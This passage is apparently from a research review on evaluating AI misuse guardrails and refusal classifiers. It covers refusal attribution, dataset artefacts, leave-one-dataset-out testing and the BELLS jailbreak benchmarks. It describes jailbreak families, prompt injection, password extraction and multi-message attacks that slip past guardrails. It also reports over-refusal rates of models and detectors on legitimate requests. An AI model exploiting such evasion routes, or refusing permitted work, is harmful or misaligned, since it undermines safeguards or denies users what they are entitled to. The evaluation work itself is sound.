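Similarly, the correct labels for some BioTIER prompts depend on who is asking, even though the labelling process was unusually careful. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the 542 prompts, and each prompt needed consensus approval after three rounds of expert review. The set contains 249 prompts on the most dangerous topics, 149 on dual-use research and 144 on related biology that models should always answer. For general users, a model should refuse both the dangerous and the dual-use prompts. But Marshall and colleagues would let verified scientists have answers to the dual-use prompts, so 149 of the 398 "refuse" labels, or 37 percent, would be wrong for those users. They also say that expert classification involves subjective judgement about risk thresholds.

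Marshall and colleagues ran the test on 52 models, without simulating credentials. Of the prompts that should have been refused, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4 percent, the highest rate, and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3 percent of the prompts it should have answered. These percentages measure how closely each model's refusals match the experts' policy. Marshall and colleagues treat an answer as an upper limit on access to information, since it may be wrong or useless in practice.

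The scores also went out of date within weeks of the first run. When the team reran four models on 2 July 2026, three had changed substantially. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal score had risen by 28 percentage points, while GPT-5.5's had fallen by 15 and Grok 4.20's by 12. Almost all of Gemini's refusals now came from a filter in the service around the model, which had produced none before. A tester who recorded only "Gemini refused" would have missed this change.

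### Which component refused

Misidentifying the source of a refusal matters most when a customer adds a gate to a model that already has safeguards. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) used assistants that answer biology questions to work out how to attribute refusals to the gate or to the existing safeguards.

A request first goes to the company that provides the model. The provider either refuses, which nothing later in the chain can undo, or returns a draft answer. An added controller then reads the request and the draft, and chooses to allow, warn, redact or refuse. Mahato counts everything except "allow" as an intervention. Let *P* be 1 if the provider refused and 0 otherwise, and let *D* be 1 if the controller intervened on a draft. The final result is

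*I* = *P* + (1 − *P*)*D*.

The controller's action affects the outcome only when *P* is zero. Mahato defines selectivity as the share of riskier prompts that led to an intervention minus the share of matched benign prompts that did, which is Youden's *J*. Averaging the equation over both groups splits selectivity exactly into a provider's part and a controller's part. It also gives a minimum false-alarm rate. If the provider alone refuses 30 percent of legitimate requests and the limit on such refusals is 20 percent, no added controller can bring the system within the limit.

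The main experiment paired each of two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with each of three controllers, giving six configurations. Two controllers were language models acting as moderators, one Claude and one Gemini. The third was a simple program that scored phrases and formatting. To pass, a configuration needed an upper confidence bound of at most 20 percent on interventions in ordinary laboratory tasks, and a lower bound above zero on selectivity across 47 matched sets of prompts. Mahato fixed these criteria before collecting the data, and counted the study as a success if at least two configurations passed.

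Exactly two passed, both with Opus. The table shows them with the two Gemini configurations that met the limit on interventions but failed on selectivity:

| Model and controller | Total selectivity | Provider's part | Controller's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, Gemini moderator (pass) | +51.1 | +55.3 | −4.3 |
| Opus, phrase scorer (pass) | +55.3 | +55.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini, Gemini moderator (fail) | +6.4 | 0.0 | +6.4 |
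| Gemini, phrase scorer (fail) | +2.1 | 0.0 | +2.1 |

All figures are percentage points, and rounding accounts for small discrepancies. With Opus, the provider refused all 47 riskier prompts and 21 of the 47 benign ones, which gives its 55.3 points. No riskier prompt reached a controller, so neither controller could have improved the result. Every valid decision the Gemini moderator made on Opus drafts was "allow". Its −4.3 points came from two malformed outputs on benign prompts, which the scoring rule counted as interventions. Someone who looked only at the final actions would have concluded that this moderator blocked prompts selectively.

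With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the provider refused none of the matched prompts, so the controllers had a chance to contribute, but their estimated effects were small, with lower bounds well below zero. The other two configurations used the Claude moderator, which broke the required output format in 62 percent of its calls with Opus and 72 percent with Gemini.

Controllers did better in an earlier analysis, which Mahato designed after seeing the data and used to generate hypotheses. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose provider also refused none of the matched prompts, a Claude moderator reached a selectivity of 59.6 points and intervened on only 3.3 percent of held-out legitimate questions. This result suggests that an added controller can help, but the later experiment did not confirm it.

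The two passing configurations also intervened far less often on ordinary laboratory tasks (3.7 and 0 percent) than on the matched benign prompts, which were close to the dangerous ones (48.9 and 44.7 percent). So Mahato tested both configurations on 104 new matched pairs from another benchmark, BioCalibrate, and applied the 20 percent limit to the benign prompts in those pairs.

Both policies still had positive selectivity, at 48.1 points with the Gemini moderator and 61.5 with the phrase scorer. But they intervened on 40.4 and 29.8 percent of the benign prompts, with upper bounds of 51.8 and 40.9 percent, so both failed. The provider alone had refused 31 of the 104 benign prompts, so the intervention rate was already above the limit before either controller acted. This time 12 prompts that should have led to a refusal reached the controllers. The phrase scorer caught three of them without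 blocking any more benign prompts, a real but very small contribution.

### What remains in the answer

A controller may record "redact" but leave the dangerous part of the answer in place, so even if we know which component acted, we can't be sure what the user received. Reading every answer is slow, so Mahato tested whether three language models could check them instead.

The test gave the judges pairs of answers with a known difference. In many pairs, one version contained an extra placeholder sentence, such as an instruction to complete one unnamed action before another, and the judges had to score both versions on several qualities at once. They got the direction of the difference right in 36 to 59 percent of cases, but the requirement was 90 percent. Each judge was right at most 22 percent of the time on its worst quality. Swapping the order of the two answers reversed 13 to 20 percent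 of the comparisons, above the limit of 10 percent. None of the judges qualified, so Mahato made no claim about whether the controllers removed dangerous content.

Part of the problem was how the judges were asked. In a follow-up with 8,640 judgements, accuracy rose from 53.3 to 71.7 percent when the judges considered one quality at a time and answered "more", "less" or "same". A judge might also reasonably ignore a placeholder sentence, because it contains no actual procedure. The failure is therefore a reason not to rely on these judges with these instructions, but it doesn't show that language models can't recognise dangerous content. Marshall and colleagues also used three models as judges, and these reached consensus on about 96 percent of the answers they graded. But they only had to decide whether the requested substance was present, which is easier than measuring how much of it a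 redaction removed.

### The strongest claim each result supports

Mahato lists the most that each piece of evidence can establish, which in slightly simplified form is:

| Evidence | Result | Strongest supported claim |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | Two of six configurations passed | Some of the tested configurations can meet the criteria |
| Division of credit | Provider +55.3 points, controllers −4.3 and 0.0 | Both passes reflect one provider's behaviour |
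| 104 new pairs | Selectivity stayed positive | The system distinguishes the pairs in this benchmark |
| Benign prompts in those pairs | Upper bounds of 51.8% and 40.9% | None for access that is both selective and within the limit |
| Automated judges | None qualified | None about the removal of dangerous content |
| Real-world outcomes | Not measured | None about reduced biological risk |

The claims that survive have further limits. Mahato divided the credit after seeing the results, although the division is arithmetic on recorded actions and leaves little room for choice. The controllers were diagnostic examples, not production defences. An attempt to repeat the test with another provider's model produced no data because the model was unavailable, so the evidence for the provider effect comes only from Opus, and the effect may change when Anthropic updates its safeguards. No one has independently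 confirmed that the benchmark labels represent correct policy.

Like other generated prompts, the 104 new pairs probably amount to fewer than 104 independent trials. BioCalibrate started with 30 hand-written questions and used a model to generate variants. The available records don't link each pair to its original question, so Mahato could not correct the confidence intervals for this dependence. Both policies would still fail with wider intervals, because they had already blocked more than 20 percent of the benign prompts, but the evidence that the selectivity carries over to new questions would be weaker.

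## Cues left by the way a dataset was made

A classifier can score well without learning anything about misuse if its harmful and legitimate prompts came from different sources. Suppose a researcher asks a model to write 500 harmful requests and takes 500 legitimate ones from a company's support forum. The generated requests will probably have tidy punctuation and similar openings, while the forum posts will have typos and product names. A classifier trained on half of these prompts can sort the other half by punctuation. It will do much worse on real traffic, where people who mean harm also make typos.

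A feature like this, which comes from how the data were made and predicts the label by accident, is called a dataset artefact. Held-out prompts contain it too, so testing on them doesn't expose it. Researchers testing network security tools had the same problem more than 25 years ago.

### The simulated air force base

With funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran two large evaluations of intrusion detection systems in 1998 and 1999. These programs watch a computer network for signs of attack. Real network traffic contains private emails and passwords, so the laboratory simulated the traffic of an air force base and inserted attacks at known times.

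Eight organisations entered 18 systems in the 1999 round. They had three weeks of traffic for development, and the systems were ranked on two further weeks containing 201 attacks. The top four detected 40 to 55 percent of the attacks they were designed to detect, with no more than 100 false alarms.

McHugh objected in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000) that nobody had shown the simulated traffic to be a fair substitute for real traffic. The laboratory had matched some properties, such as the word frequencies in emails, but McHugh found no sign that it had checked whether a detector would raise as many false alarms on the simulation as on a real network. Real traffic contains many malformed packets that look suspicious but are harmless, and the simulation seemed to have left them out. The simulated traffic was also very light, averaging at most about 50 kilobits per second on the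 days McHugh sampled, compared with about 500 for a single university building with 100 workstations.

McHugh accepted that an artificial test might still give the right answer, but thought it was up to the experimenters to show this. McHugh also relayed a warning from Stephen Moshier, an early researcher in word-spotting (detecting chosen words in speech). Moshier had compared techniques on test collections and found that the outcome changed with the collection.

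Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, showed that the simulation could change the results a great deal. They built a detector that they said "could not possibly work". It looks at one byte in the first packet of each incoming connection, records which of the 256 possible values occur during training, and afterwards raises an alarm for any new value. The best version, which used the third byte of the sender's address, detected 79 of 177 attacks (45 percent) with 43 false alarms, which would have been competitive with the top systems of 1999.

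The trick worked because the simulated training traffic came from only 29 outside addresses, so a new address was a good sign of an attack. Mahoney and Chan recorded traffic from 24,924 addresses on a real university server, and more than half of those addresses appeared only in the second half of the recording. When they mixed this traffic into the simulation, the same version of the detector caught no attacks.

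Another artefact was in a counter that each packet carries, which drops by one at every router the packet passes. In many attack packets, the counter was one lower than in ordinary traffic. Mahoney and Chan believe this happened because the laboratory generated attacks and ordinary traffic on different machines. A detector that used the counter could therefore find attacks through a detail of the test equipment.

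To fix this, they proposed keeping the simulated attacks and adding real traffic as background. They tried this on several detectors, including LERAD, a more serious system of their own. At 100 false alarms, LERAD detected 87 attacks in the pure simulation and 30 in one of the mixtures. They then judged whether the feature that triggered each detection had anything to do with the attack, using criteria they call somewhat subjective. By these criteria, 49 of the 87 detections were legitimate, as were 25 of the 30. Total detections fell by about two-thirds, but the legitimate share rose from 56% to 83%. The number of legitimate detections also fell by about half, so the clean background had been making real detection easier as well as allowing spurious detections.

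KDnuggets (2007), a data-science newsletter, noted that despite these criticisms researchers had kept using the DARPA data, and a competition dataset derived from it, for lack of anything better. Sommer and Paxson's *Outside the Closed World* (2010) examined why machine-learning intrusion detectors were so rare in practice despite all the research on them. Among other things, it recommended that researchers find out what a detector responds to instead of only counting its detections.

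*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) found related problems in tests of Android malware classifiers, whose published F1 scores of up to 0.99 had made malware detection seem nearly solved. Some experiments had split the apps without regard to date, so a classifier could be trained on newer apps and tested on older ones, which can't happen in deployment. Others used an unrealistic proportion of malware. The paper proposed rules against both, including that every training app must be older than every test app, and applied them to three classifiers on 129,000 apps spanning over three years. The extended version (2024) adds that performance may be inconsistent over time even if developers keep retraining.

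By then such mistakes had a standard catalogue, *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), in which Arp and colleagues describe ten pitfalls and find them even in papers at top conferences. The pitfalls include spurious correlations, data snooping (letting information from the test leak into development) and evaluation only in the laboratory. The review *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) says that reading this catalogue and an older guide to malware experiments is a better use of a week than any amount of extra tuning.

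### Eighteen datasets in one benchmark

Developers of prompt classifiers often combine existing datasets because no single one covers every kind of attack. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tests how this affects the scores, using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47 percent of them malicious. The malicious prompts include requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, attempts to extract hidden information, and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Each label is based only on the text, not on who the user is, so the study covers only the part of a gate that judges content.

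Of the 17 datasets left after Fomin merged two that share a format, six are entirely malicious, five are entirely benign, and six are mixed. Anything that reveals that a prompt came from one of the 11 single-label datasets also reveals its label.

Some of these cues are easy to find. The benchmark includes about 10,000 prompts from Mosscap, a collection of attempts to make a model reveal a password. They all come with the same system message, an instruction to protect that password, so a classifier that detects this message can mark every Mosscap prompt as malicious without using what the attacker wrote. Similarly, every prompt in LLMail, a set of email attacks, has a subject line followed by a body. The benchmark also includes 10,000 ordinary instructions, all benign, from Dolly-15k, the Databricks collection that Almheiri's team also used.

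The published counts suggest how much a classifier could gain from recognizing which dataset a prompt came from. A rule that used only this information, giving every prompt its dataset's more common label, would label about 90 percent of the 105,000 prompts correctly. It would have no basis for labeling a prompt from anywhere else.

A prompt's source dataset is also easy to recognise. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from. Accuracy was 96.6 percent with a processed form of a language model's activations and 89.1 percent with the raw activations that the study's main classifiers use. Random guessing would be right 5.6 percent of the time.

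Recognising a prompt's source can't fully explain a high score on this benchmark. In one dataset, half the prompts are malicious, so knowing the source would help very little, yet the main classifier reached 94.5 percent accuracy on held-out prompts. But the malicious and benign halves of a mixed dataset can also have different origins, and so contain their own artefacts.

### Leaving one dataset out

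Researchers usually test such a classifier with five-fold cross-validation. They shuffle all the prompts, divide them into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, then repeat until every part has served as the test set. Each part contains prompts from nearly every dataset, so almost every test prompt comes from a dataset that also supplied training prompts.

A leave-one-dataset-out test, or LODO, divides the data by source instead. With datasets *D*₁ to *D*ₖ, the result for dataset *i* is

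LODOᵢ = Metric(*f*₋ᵢ, *D*ᵢ),

where *f*₋ᵢ is a classifier trained on every dataset except *D*ᵢ, and the metric can be accuracy or any other score. The researcher trains one classifier per dataset and can then report the results separately or pool all the predictions. Researchers in other areas of machine learning already used this kind of test. Fomin applied it to prompt attacks and measured how far it differs from cross-validation.

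The main classifiers are linear probes. After a language model processes the prompt, a probe multiplies each of the model's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. Training a probe takes little compute, which helps because the test requires 17 of them.

Fomin compares the two tests mainly by AUC, the area under the curve that plots the share of attacks caught against the false-alarm rate across all thresholds. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so it is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking.

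| Model that supplies the activations | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

For the classifier on Llama, the fall from 0.996 to 0.912 means it went from ranking 0.4 percent of pairs wrongly to 8.8 percent, which is 22 times as many errors. An ordinary held-out test set didn't reveal the problem, since the classifier scored 0.997 on it.

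Six datasets have official test sets, so Fomin could also compare accuracy on new prompts from a familiar source with accuracy when the whole source was new:

| Dataset | Source in training | Source left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron (business emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
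| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy figures for each dataset come from different samples of it, so a small difference between them is weak evidence of a real one. This matters most for Deepset, whose official test set has only 116 prompts.

For someone who runs a gate, the separate results are more useful than the average. All the Enron emails are benign, so 82.6 percent accuracy means that the classifier flagged about one ordinary business email in six. On Dolly it flagged only 0.4 percent of prompts. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, but the classifier caught 90.8 percent of those in AdvBench and 42.8 percent of those in HarmBench. Changing the language model could also reverse a result. On InjecAgent, a set of injections placed in the output of software tools, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9 percent of the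 attacks and the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

Thresholds didn't carry over well either. The threshold with the best F1 score ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across left-out datasets. An operator who sets a threshold to allow 1 percent false alarms on familiar prompts therefore has little assurance of the same rate on unfamiliar ones, even if the classifier still ranks them fairly well.

### What the gap does and doesn't measure

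A left-out dataset can be harder for reasons other than artefacts, so artefacts may not explain the whole gap. Leaving Mosscap out of the training data also removes nearly all the examples of password extraction, and the classifier may do worse because it has seen few attacks of this kind. The datasets also come from different teams, which may have defined malicious and benign differently.

The pooled AUC compares scores from 17 separately trained classifiers. If some of them tend to give higher scores than others, the pooled AUC is lower even when each classifier ranks its own prompts well. This part of the gap reflects a real problem, since the same inconsistency would affect a deployed gate with a single threshold, but it isn't evidence that the classifiers relied on the source.

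Fomin checked whether single-label datasets account for the gap. On five mixed datasets, the gap was still 12.5 points, and including a sixth, which is 95 percent malicious, raises it to 41.1. The gap therefore doesn't depend on single-label datasets. The 8.4-point average for Llama understates the problem on mixed datasets because it includes several benign datasets that are easy under either test.

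Fomin also looked for the cues directly, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features that ideally stand for one concept each. A probe trained on these features gives each a weight. If the probe relies on a feature only because of one dataset, the feature's weight should shrink or change sign when the probe is trained without that dataset. Fomin left out each dataset in turn, divided the feature's resulting weight by its weight with all datasets present, and called the feature a shortcut if the lowest of these ratios was below one half.

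By this measure, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama (28 percent) and 22 of the 50 on Gemma were shortcuts. These counts depend on the cut-off of one half, and other reasonable cut-offs would put the share on Llama between 14 and 56 percent.

Removing the 14 shortcuts on Llama changed AUC by only 0.1 points. Fomin concludes that the study doesn't show that shortcuts cause the gap, and suggests that other features made up for the missing ones. That is plausible, because format, vocabulary and typical length can all identify a dataset. If the remaining features still identify the source, removing the 14 shortcuts doesn't test what would happen without source cues. The study does establish that performance drops on new sources and that the activations contain plenty of information about the source, but not that this information causes the drop.

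### Seven attempts to close it

Fomin tried seven standard remedies, the last on Gemma and the others on Llama. The table gives the change in the overall leave-one-dataset-out result.

| Remedy | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Penalise the classifier for keeping information about the source | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the source | −1.75 |
| Give prompts from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
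| The same, with a milder weighting | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and benign prompts | 0.0 |
| Delete the identified shortcut features | +0.7 |

None of the remedies came close to closing an 8-point gap. The tuning was not exhaustive, so a better-tuned version of one of them might close more of it. The first remedy, for example, gave quite different results on individual datasets from one training run to another.

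The second remedy is the most informative because it made results worse. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect (−0.02 points on average), so the loss came from removing those particular directions. The effect also varied widely by dataset, with LLMail improving by 21.4 points and InjecAgent losing 34.4. Fomin takes this as evidence that information about the source and information about safety partly overlap. For example, Mosscap differs from the other datasets partly because its prompts are attempts to steal a password, which is also a good reason to block them, so a method that removes everything peculiar to Mosscap will also remove this safety information.

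Keeping such cues out of a dataset is probably easier than removing them later. Almheiri et al. paired each training question with two roles that could ask it and two that couldn't, so the question's wording alone couldn't predict the label. Having the same people write a legitimate counterpart to each harmful prompt, in the same format and at a similar length, can give some of the same protection. This isn't possible for existing public datasets that were collected separately as all-malicious or all-benign. For those, training a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from is a quick check for such cues, and a leave-one-dataset-out test gives a better estimate of performance on new data than cross-validation.

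That estimate can still be wrong in either direction. It will be too optimistic if the remaining datasets closely resemble the one left out, as AdvBench and HarmBench resemble each other. When Fomin left out both at once, the share of harmful requests caught fell from about 70 to 45 percent. About a tenth of the prompts, all of them benign, also had exact copies in another dataset, so some of the left-out prompts were not new to the classifier. The estimate may be too pessimistic if the left-out dataset is stranger than anything real users send. And since the prompts are fixed, it doesn't measure how well the classifier handles attackers who adapt.

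### Public prompts and new ones

Only someone who controls the training can run a leave-one-dataset-out test. Many organisations adopt a guardrail, a ready-made classifier that screens prompts for another model, and may not know what data its developer trained it on. Public collections of harmful prompts are an obvious source. If the developer used one and a customer later tests the guardrail on the same collection, the guardrail may classify prompts correctly because it was trained on them. This is called test-set contamination. It differs from a dataset artefact because the guardrail may have memorised individual prompts, or near copies of them, instead of learning the collection's style.

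Writing new prompts is a direct way to look for contamination. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran ten openly available guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. The public prompts include jailbreaks shared online in 2022 and 2023, which developers had plenty of time to collect. The new prompts often present a request as academic research or company security work.

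Qwen3Guard-8B, a guardrail from Alibaba, had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0 percent. Its accuracy fell 57.2 points on the new prompts, to 33.8 percent. All nine guardrails in the published comparison did worse on the new prompts, by at least 6.5 points.

However, the two sets contain very different proportions of legitimate prompts. Young's totals imply that the public set has 800 prompts a guardrail should refuse and 500 it should allow, while the new set has 135 to refuse and 10 to allow. (The paper's list of sources contains 100 more legitimate prompts than its total, but the published accuracies fit the total.) A guardrail that lets nearly everything through will therefore score much higher on the public set than on the new one, even if it is equally poor at catching harmful prompts in both.

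The published figures are detailed enough to correct for this. The table shows, for five of the guardrails, the share of harmful prompts each one blocked. It gives ranges because the paper doesn't report how each guardrail handled the 10 new legitimate prompts.

| Guardrail | Published drop in accuracy | Harmful prompts blocked, public | Harmful prompts blocked, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 points | 90–91% | 29–36% |
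| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 points | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 27.8 points | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 points | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 points | 49–51% | 46–53% |

After the correction, Qwen3Guard-8B still shows a drop of somewhere between 53 and 62 points, while LlamaGuard-3-8B shows almost no drop. LlamaGuard-3-8B blocked about a fifth of harmful public prompts and a similar share of the new ones, and its accuracy fell because the new set had so few legitimate prompts for it to let through. So the conclusion that every guardrail got substantially worse on new attacks is too strong. The guardrails that did best on public prompts got much worse, but some of the others already did so poorly on public prompts that they had little room to get worse.

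### How far 145 prompts can carry the claim

Chance can't explain the result for Qwen3Guard-8B. Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 points for the new set. This assumes independent prompts, which is generous, since 75 of the 145 belong to just two categories, research framing and business framing. But even if the effective sample size were only 20, the margin would be about 21 points, and the true accuracy on prompts of this kind would still be well below 91 percent. The wording of the instructions around each prompt is also an unlikely cause, because changing it moved this guardrail's overall accuracy by only about 1 point. (For ShieldGemma-2B, the same changes moved it by 20.7 points.)

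The labels are a greater concern. One of the research-framed attacks asks how an organisation would detect and mitigate a disinformation campaign. In another prompt, listed under social engineering, a customer asks for a late refund because a grandmother has died. A guardrail built to detect harmful content could reasonably let both through. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed almost perfectly, but they may have applied a different policy from the one the guardrails were trained to apply. Some of the 57 points may therefore reflect a difference in policy over what to block.

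The new prompts also came from the person running the study, who acknowledges a possible bias towards attack styles that seemed likely to succeed. The 33.8 percent is therefore a result on one person's selection of difficult prompts, and real attacks may be easier or harder.

The new set is a particularly poor basis for choosing between guardrails. It has only 10 legitimate prompts, so false alarms barely affect a guardrail's score, and one that blocked everything would score 93 percent. Young suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B may be a better choice than Qwen3Guard-8B where an operator expects new attacks, because its accuracy dropped so little. It did score higher than Qwen3Guard-8B on the new prompts, at 49.7 percent. But over the whole test it blocked 34 percent of legitimate prompts, compared with 9 percent for Qwen3Guard-8B, and in 11 percent of its responses it answered the prompt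 instead of classifying it.

Young suspects that contamination explains why Qwen3Guard-8B did so much worse on the new prompts, but says that the data can't prove it and that the guardrail could instead have adapted too closely to the style of public prompts. The comparison can't separate these explanations because the new prompts are both unseen and different in style. The public requests from JailbreakBench, for instance, are mostly blunt, whereas most of the new ones have a plausible professional context. A guardrail that had never seen any of the public prompts might still classify the blunt ones more accurately.

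A better test of contamination would use new prompts that are as blunt as the public ones and cover the same subjects. If Qwen3Guard-8B blocked 90 percent of those as well, memorisation would be a poor explanation for its high score on the public prompts, and the professional context would be the more likely cause of the drop. If it blocked far fewer, contamination would become much more plausible. The new set includes 10 direct requests for dangerous help, but the paper doesn't report results for them separately, and 10 prompts would be too few to tell.

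## Simulated attacks compared with real ones

Most test prompts are single messages from a user with no history. Someone who wants help with a crime may send hundreds of messages over several weeks, from more than one account, without ever stating the goal. A classifier's score on test prompts predicts how it will handle this person only if these differences have little effect, and several of them change the classifier's input.

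| Dimension | Most simulated tests | What a real misuser can do |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | One | Spread a request over a long conversation |
| Accounts | None, or one | Use several, or share one with strangers |
| Persistence | Each prompt runs once | Continue for weeks |
| Claimed authority | Absent, or a stock phrase | Keep up a consistent cover story |
| Goal | Stated in the prompt | Divide it into parts that each look ordinary |
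| Language | Mostly English | Use any language the model understands |
| Tools | None | Have the model write and run programs |
| Skill in the subject | That of the person who wrote the test | Anything from beginner to professional |

Some simulated tests include attacks spread over several messages or prompts in languages other than English. *SoK* (2025), a review of jailbreak guardrails, includes 600 multi-message attacks and 315 prompts in Bengali. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) compares three guardrails on six families of attack, one of which uses a series of messages. Each of the three let through at least 98.5 percent of those multi-message sessions. Llama Guard let through only 3 percent of the prompts in another family, so its average of 38.7 percent over all six is far from its rate on either family. An attack that gets past the guardrail can still fail against the model, however. With no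 guardrail, only 16.3 percent of the multi-message attacks succeeded.

### BELLS: plain questions and known jailbreaks

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) presents BELLS, a benchmark that varies the harmfulness of a request separately from its disguise. It contains 990 undisguised prompts: 330 benign, 330 borderline and 330 harmful, with 30 harmful prompts in each of 11 categories. It also contains more than 5,000 jailbreaks made from these prompts, in three families. Syntactic jailbreaks change how the text is written, narrative ones put the request inside a story or a role, and generative ones come from a model that repeatedly rewrites the request.

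In early 2025, five guardrails and six general-purpose models were run on these prompts. The general models got a short instruction to output 1 if a prompt was harmful and 0 if it was benign. The table shows seven of the eleven systems.

| System | Plain harmful prompts caught | Jailbreaks caught | False alarms on plain benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
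| DeepSeek V3 | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| NeMo (guardrail) | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard (guardrail) | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| LLM Guard (guardrail) | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard (guardrail) | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |

(The published table seems to have the headings of its two detection columns the wrong way round. The figures it lists as adversarial match the averages of the paper's own category results for plain questions, so they appear here under plain prompts.)

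LLM Guard caught four-fifths of the jailbreaks but almost none of the plain harmful questions. It flagged none of the plain questions about malware or about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard are mainly jailbreak detectors, so these results partly reflect testing them outside their intended use. But an operator who relied on LLM Guard alone to control access would block a harmful request written as a familiar jailbreak, let through the same request asked plainly, and depend on the model to refuse it.

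The benchmark's overall score gives half its weight to avoiding false alarms and a quarter to each kind of detection. All six general models scored higher than all five guardrails, but the lowest general model, Mistral Large (0.825), was only slightly ahead of the highest guardrail, NeMo (0.820), which itself relies on a general model, GPT-3.5. GPT-4 scored highest, but it had also helped to label the prompts, which may have raised its score.

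Scores in the jailbreak column depend heavily on the mix of attacks. The harmful jailbreaks comprise 3,557 narrative prompts, 548 syntactic and 60 generative, and the researchers weighted the three families at about 70, 19 and 11 percent. A gate that caught every narrative and generative jailbreak but no syntactic ones would score 81 percent. LLM Guard scored close to this, at 79.9 percent, and Mariaccia and colleagues report that it failed on basic syntactic changes. If the three families had equal weights, the same hypothetical gate would score 67 percent, and against attackers who used only syntactic changes it would score zero. The researchers did not base the weights on the mix real attackers use, because that mix was unknown.

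Each category result is based on about 30 prompts. All six general models flagged every plain question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but by the rule of three their miss rate could still be as high as 10 percent. They flagged between 3 and 30 percent of the questions in the "expert advice" category, probably in part because their criteria for harm in that category differed from those of the benchmark's labellers.

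BELLS covers single text messages and doesn't test whether a classifier can recognise a harmful answer. Its false-alarm rate also excludes benign requests in jailbreak form, which turned out to be important.

### The rerun of 2026

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers with new datasets. On plain harmful requests, the gap BELLS had found between guardrails and general models was gone. The guardrail Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B caught 94.9 percent of these requests with no false alarms on 300 benign prompts, and the best general model caught 93.5 percent. The guardrails were also about five times faster.

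Young's study left open whether Qwen3Guard did so badly on new prompts because it had memorised the public ones, and this result helps answer that. Of the 1,100 harmful prompts in the new test, the researchers wrote or generated about 680 and took the other 420 from existing datasets. Qwen3Guard missed about 56. Even if all the misses were among the 680 new prompts, it caught about 92 percent of those. These prompts are unambiguous, whereas many of Young's came with a research or business pretext, so the pretext (or a disagreement over labels) now looks like a better explanation than memorisation. The comparison isn't exact, because Waibl and colleagues used a strict setting that also counts "controversial" prompts as harmful.

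On jailbreaks, the general models still did better. The dedicated detectors often reacted to the form of a jailbreak, regardless of what it asked for. The median dedicated detector flagged 50.4 percent of harmless requests placed in jailbreak wrappers, while the median general model flagged 14.2 percent. Lakera Guard caught 95.3 percent of the jailbreaks but flagged 81.9 percent of these harmless requests. How much this matters depends on how often legitimate users write that way, and some operators would want to block any jailbreak attempt regardless of its content. In one of the four datasets, all the harmless prompts wrap the same sentence.

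More capable general models mostly raised fewer false alarms without catching more attacks. GPT-5.4 caught 86.4 percent of the jailbreaks, compared with 90.5 percent for GPT-5.2. One of the 13 jailbreak techniques got past nearly every system, and the median system caught 11.6 percent of the attacks that used it. The new benchmark still doesn't include multi-message attacks, agents with tools or real traffic.

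### Three things a tester can hold back

All these tests use known attack styles. To learn how the classifier handles new styles, a tester can withhold some of the data during training, and the meaning of the result depends on which data the tester withholds.

| Held back from training | Question the result answers |
|---|---|
| Individual prompts | Does the gate handle more examples of the styles it was trained on? |
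| A whole attack family | Does it handle a known style that its training left out? |
| Everything after a certain date | How would a gate built on that date have done against what came next? |

Holding out a family is similar to Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out test, except that a dataset can contain several families and one family can appear in several datasets.

Results on attack families left out of training range from nearly perfect to very poor. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for attempts to extract the hidden instructions that an operator gives a model. The researchers trained it four times, leaving out a different family each time, and it caught 99.98 percent of the unseen attacks on average with no false alarms. The task is narrow because attacks in all four families are meant to extract those instructions. The benign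 test prompts also came from the same pool as the benign training prompts, so only the attacks were of a new kind.

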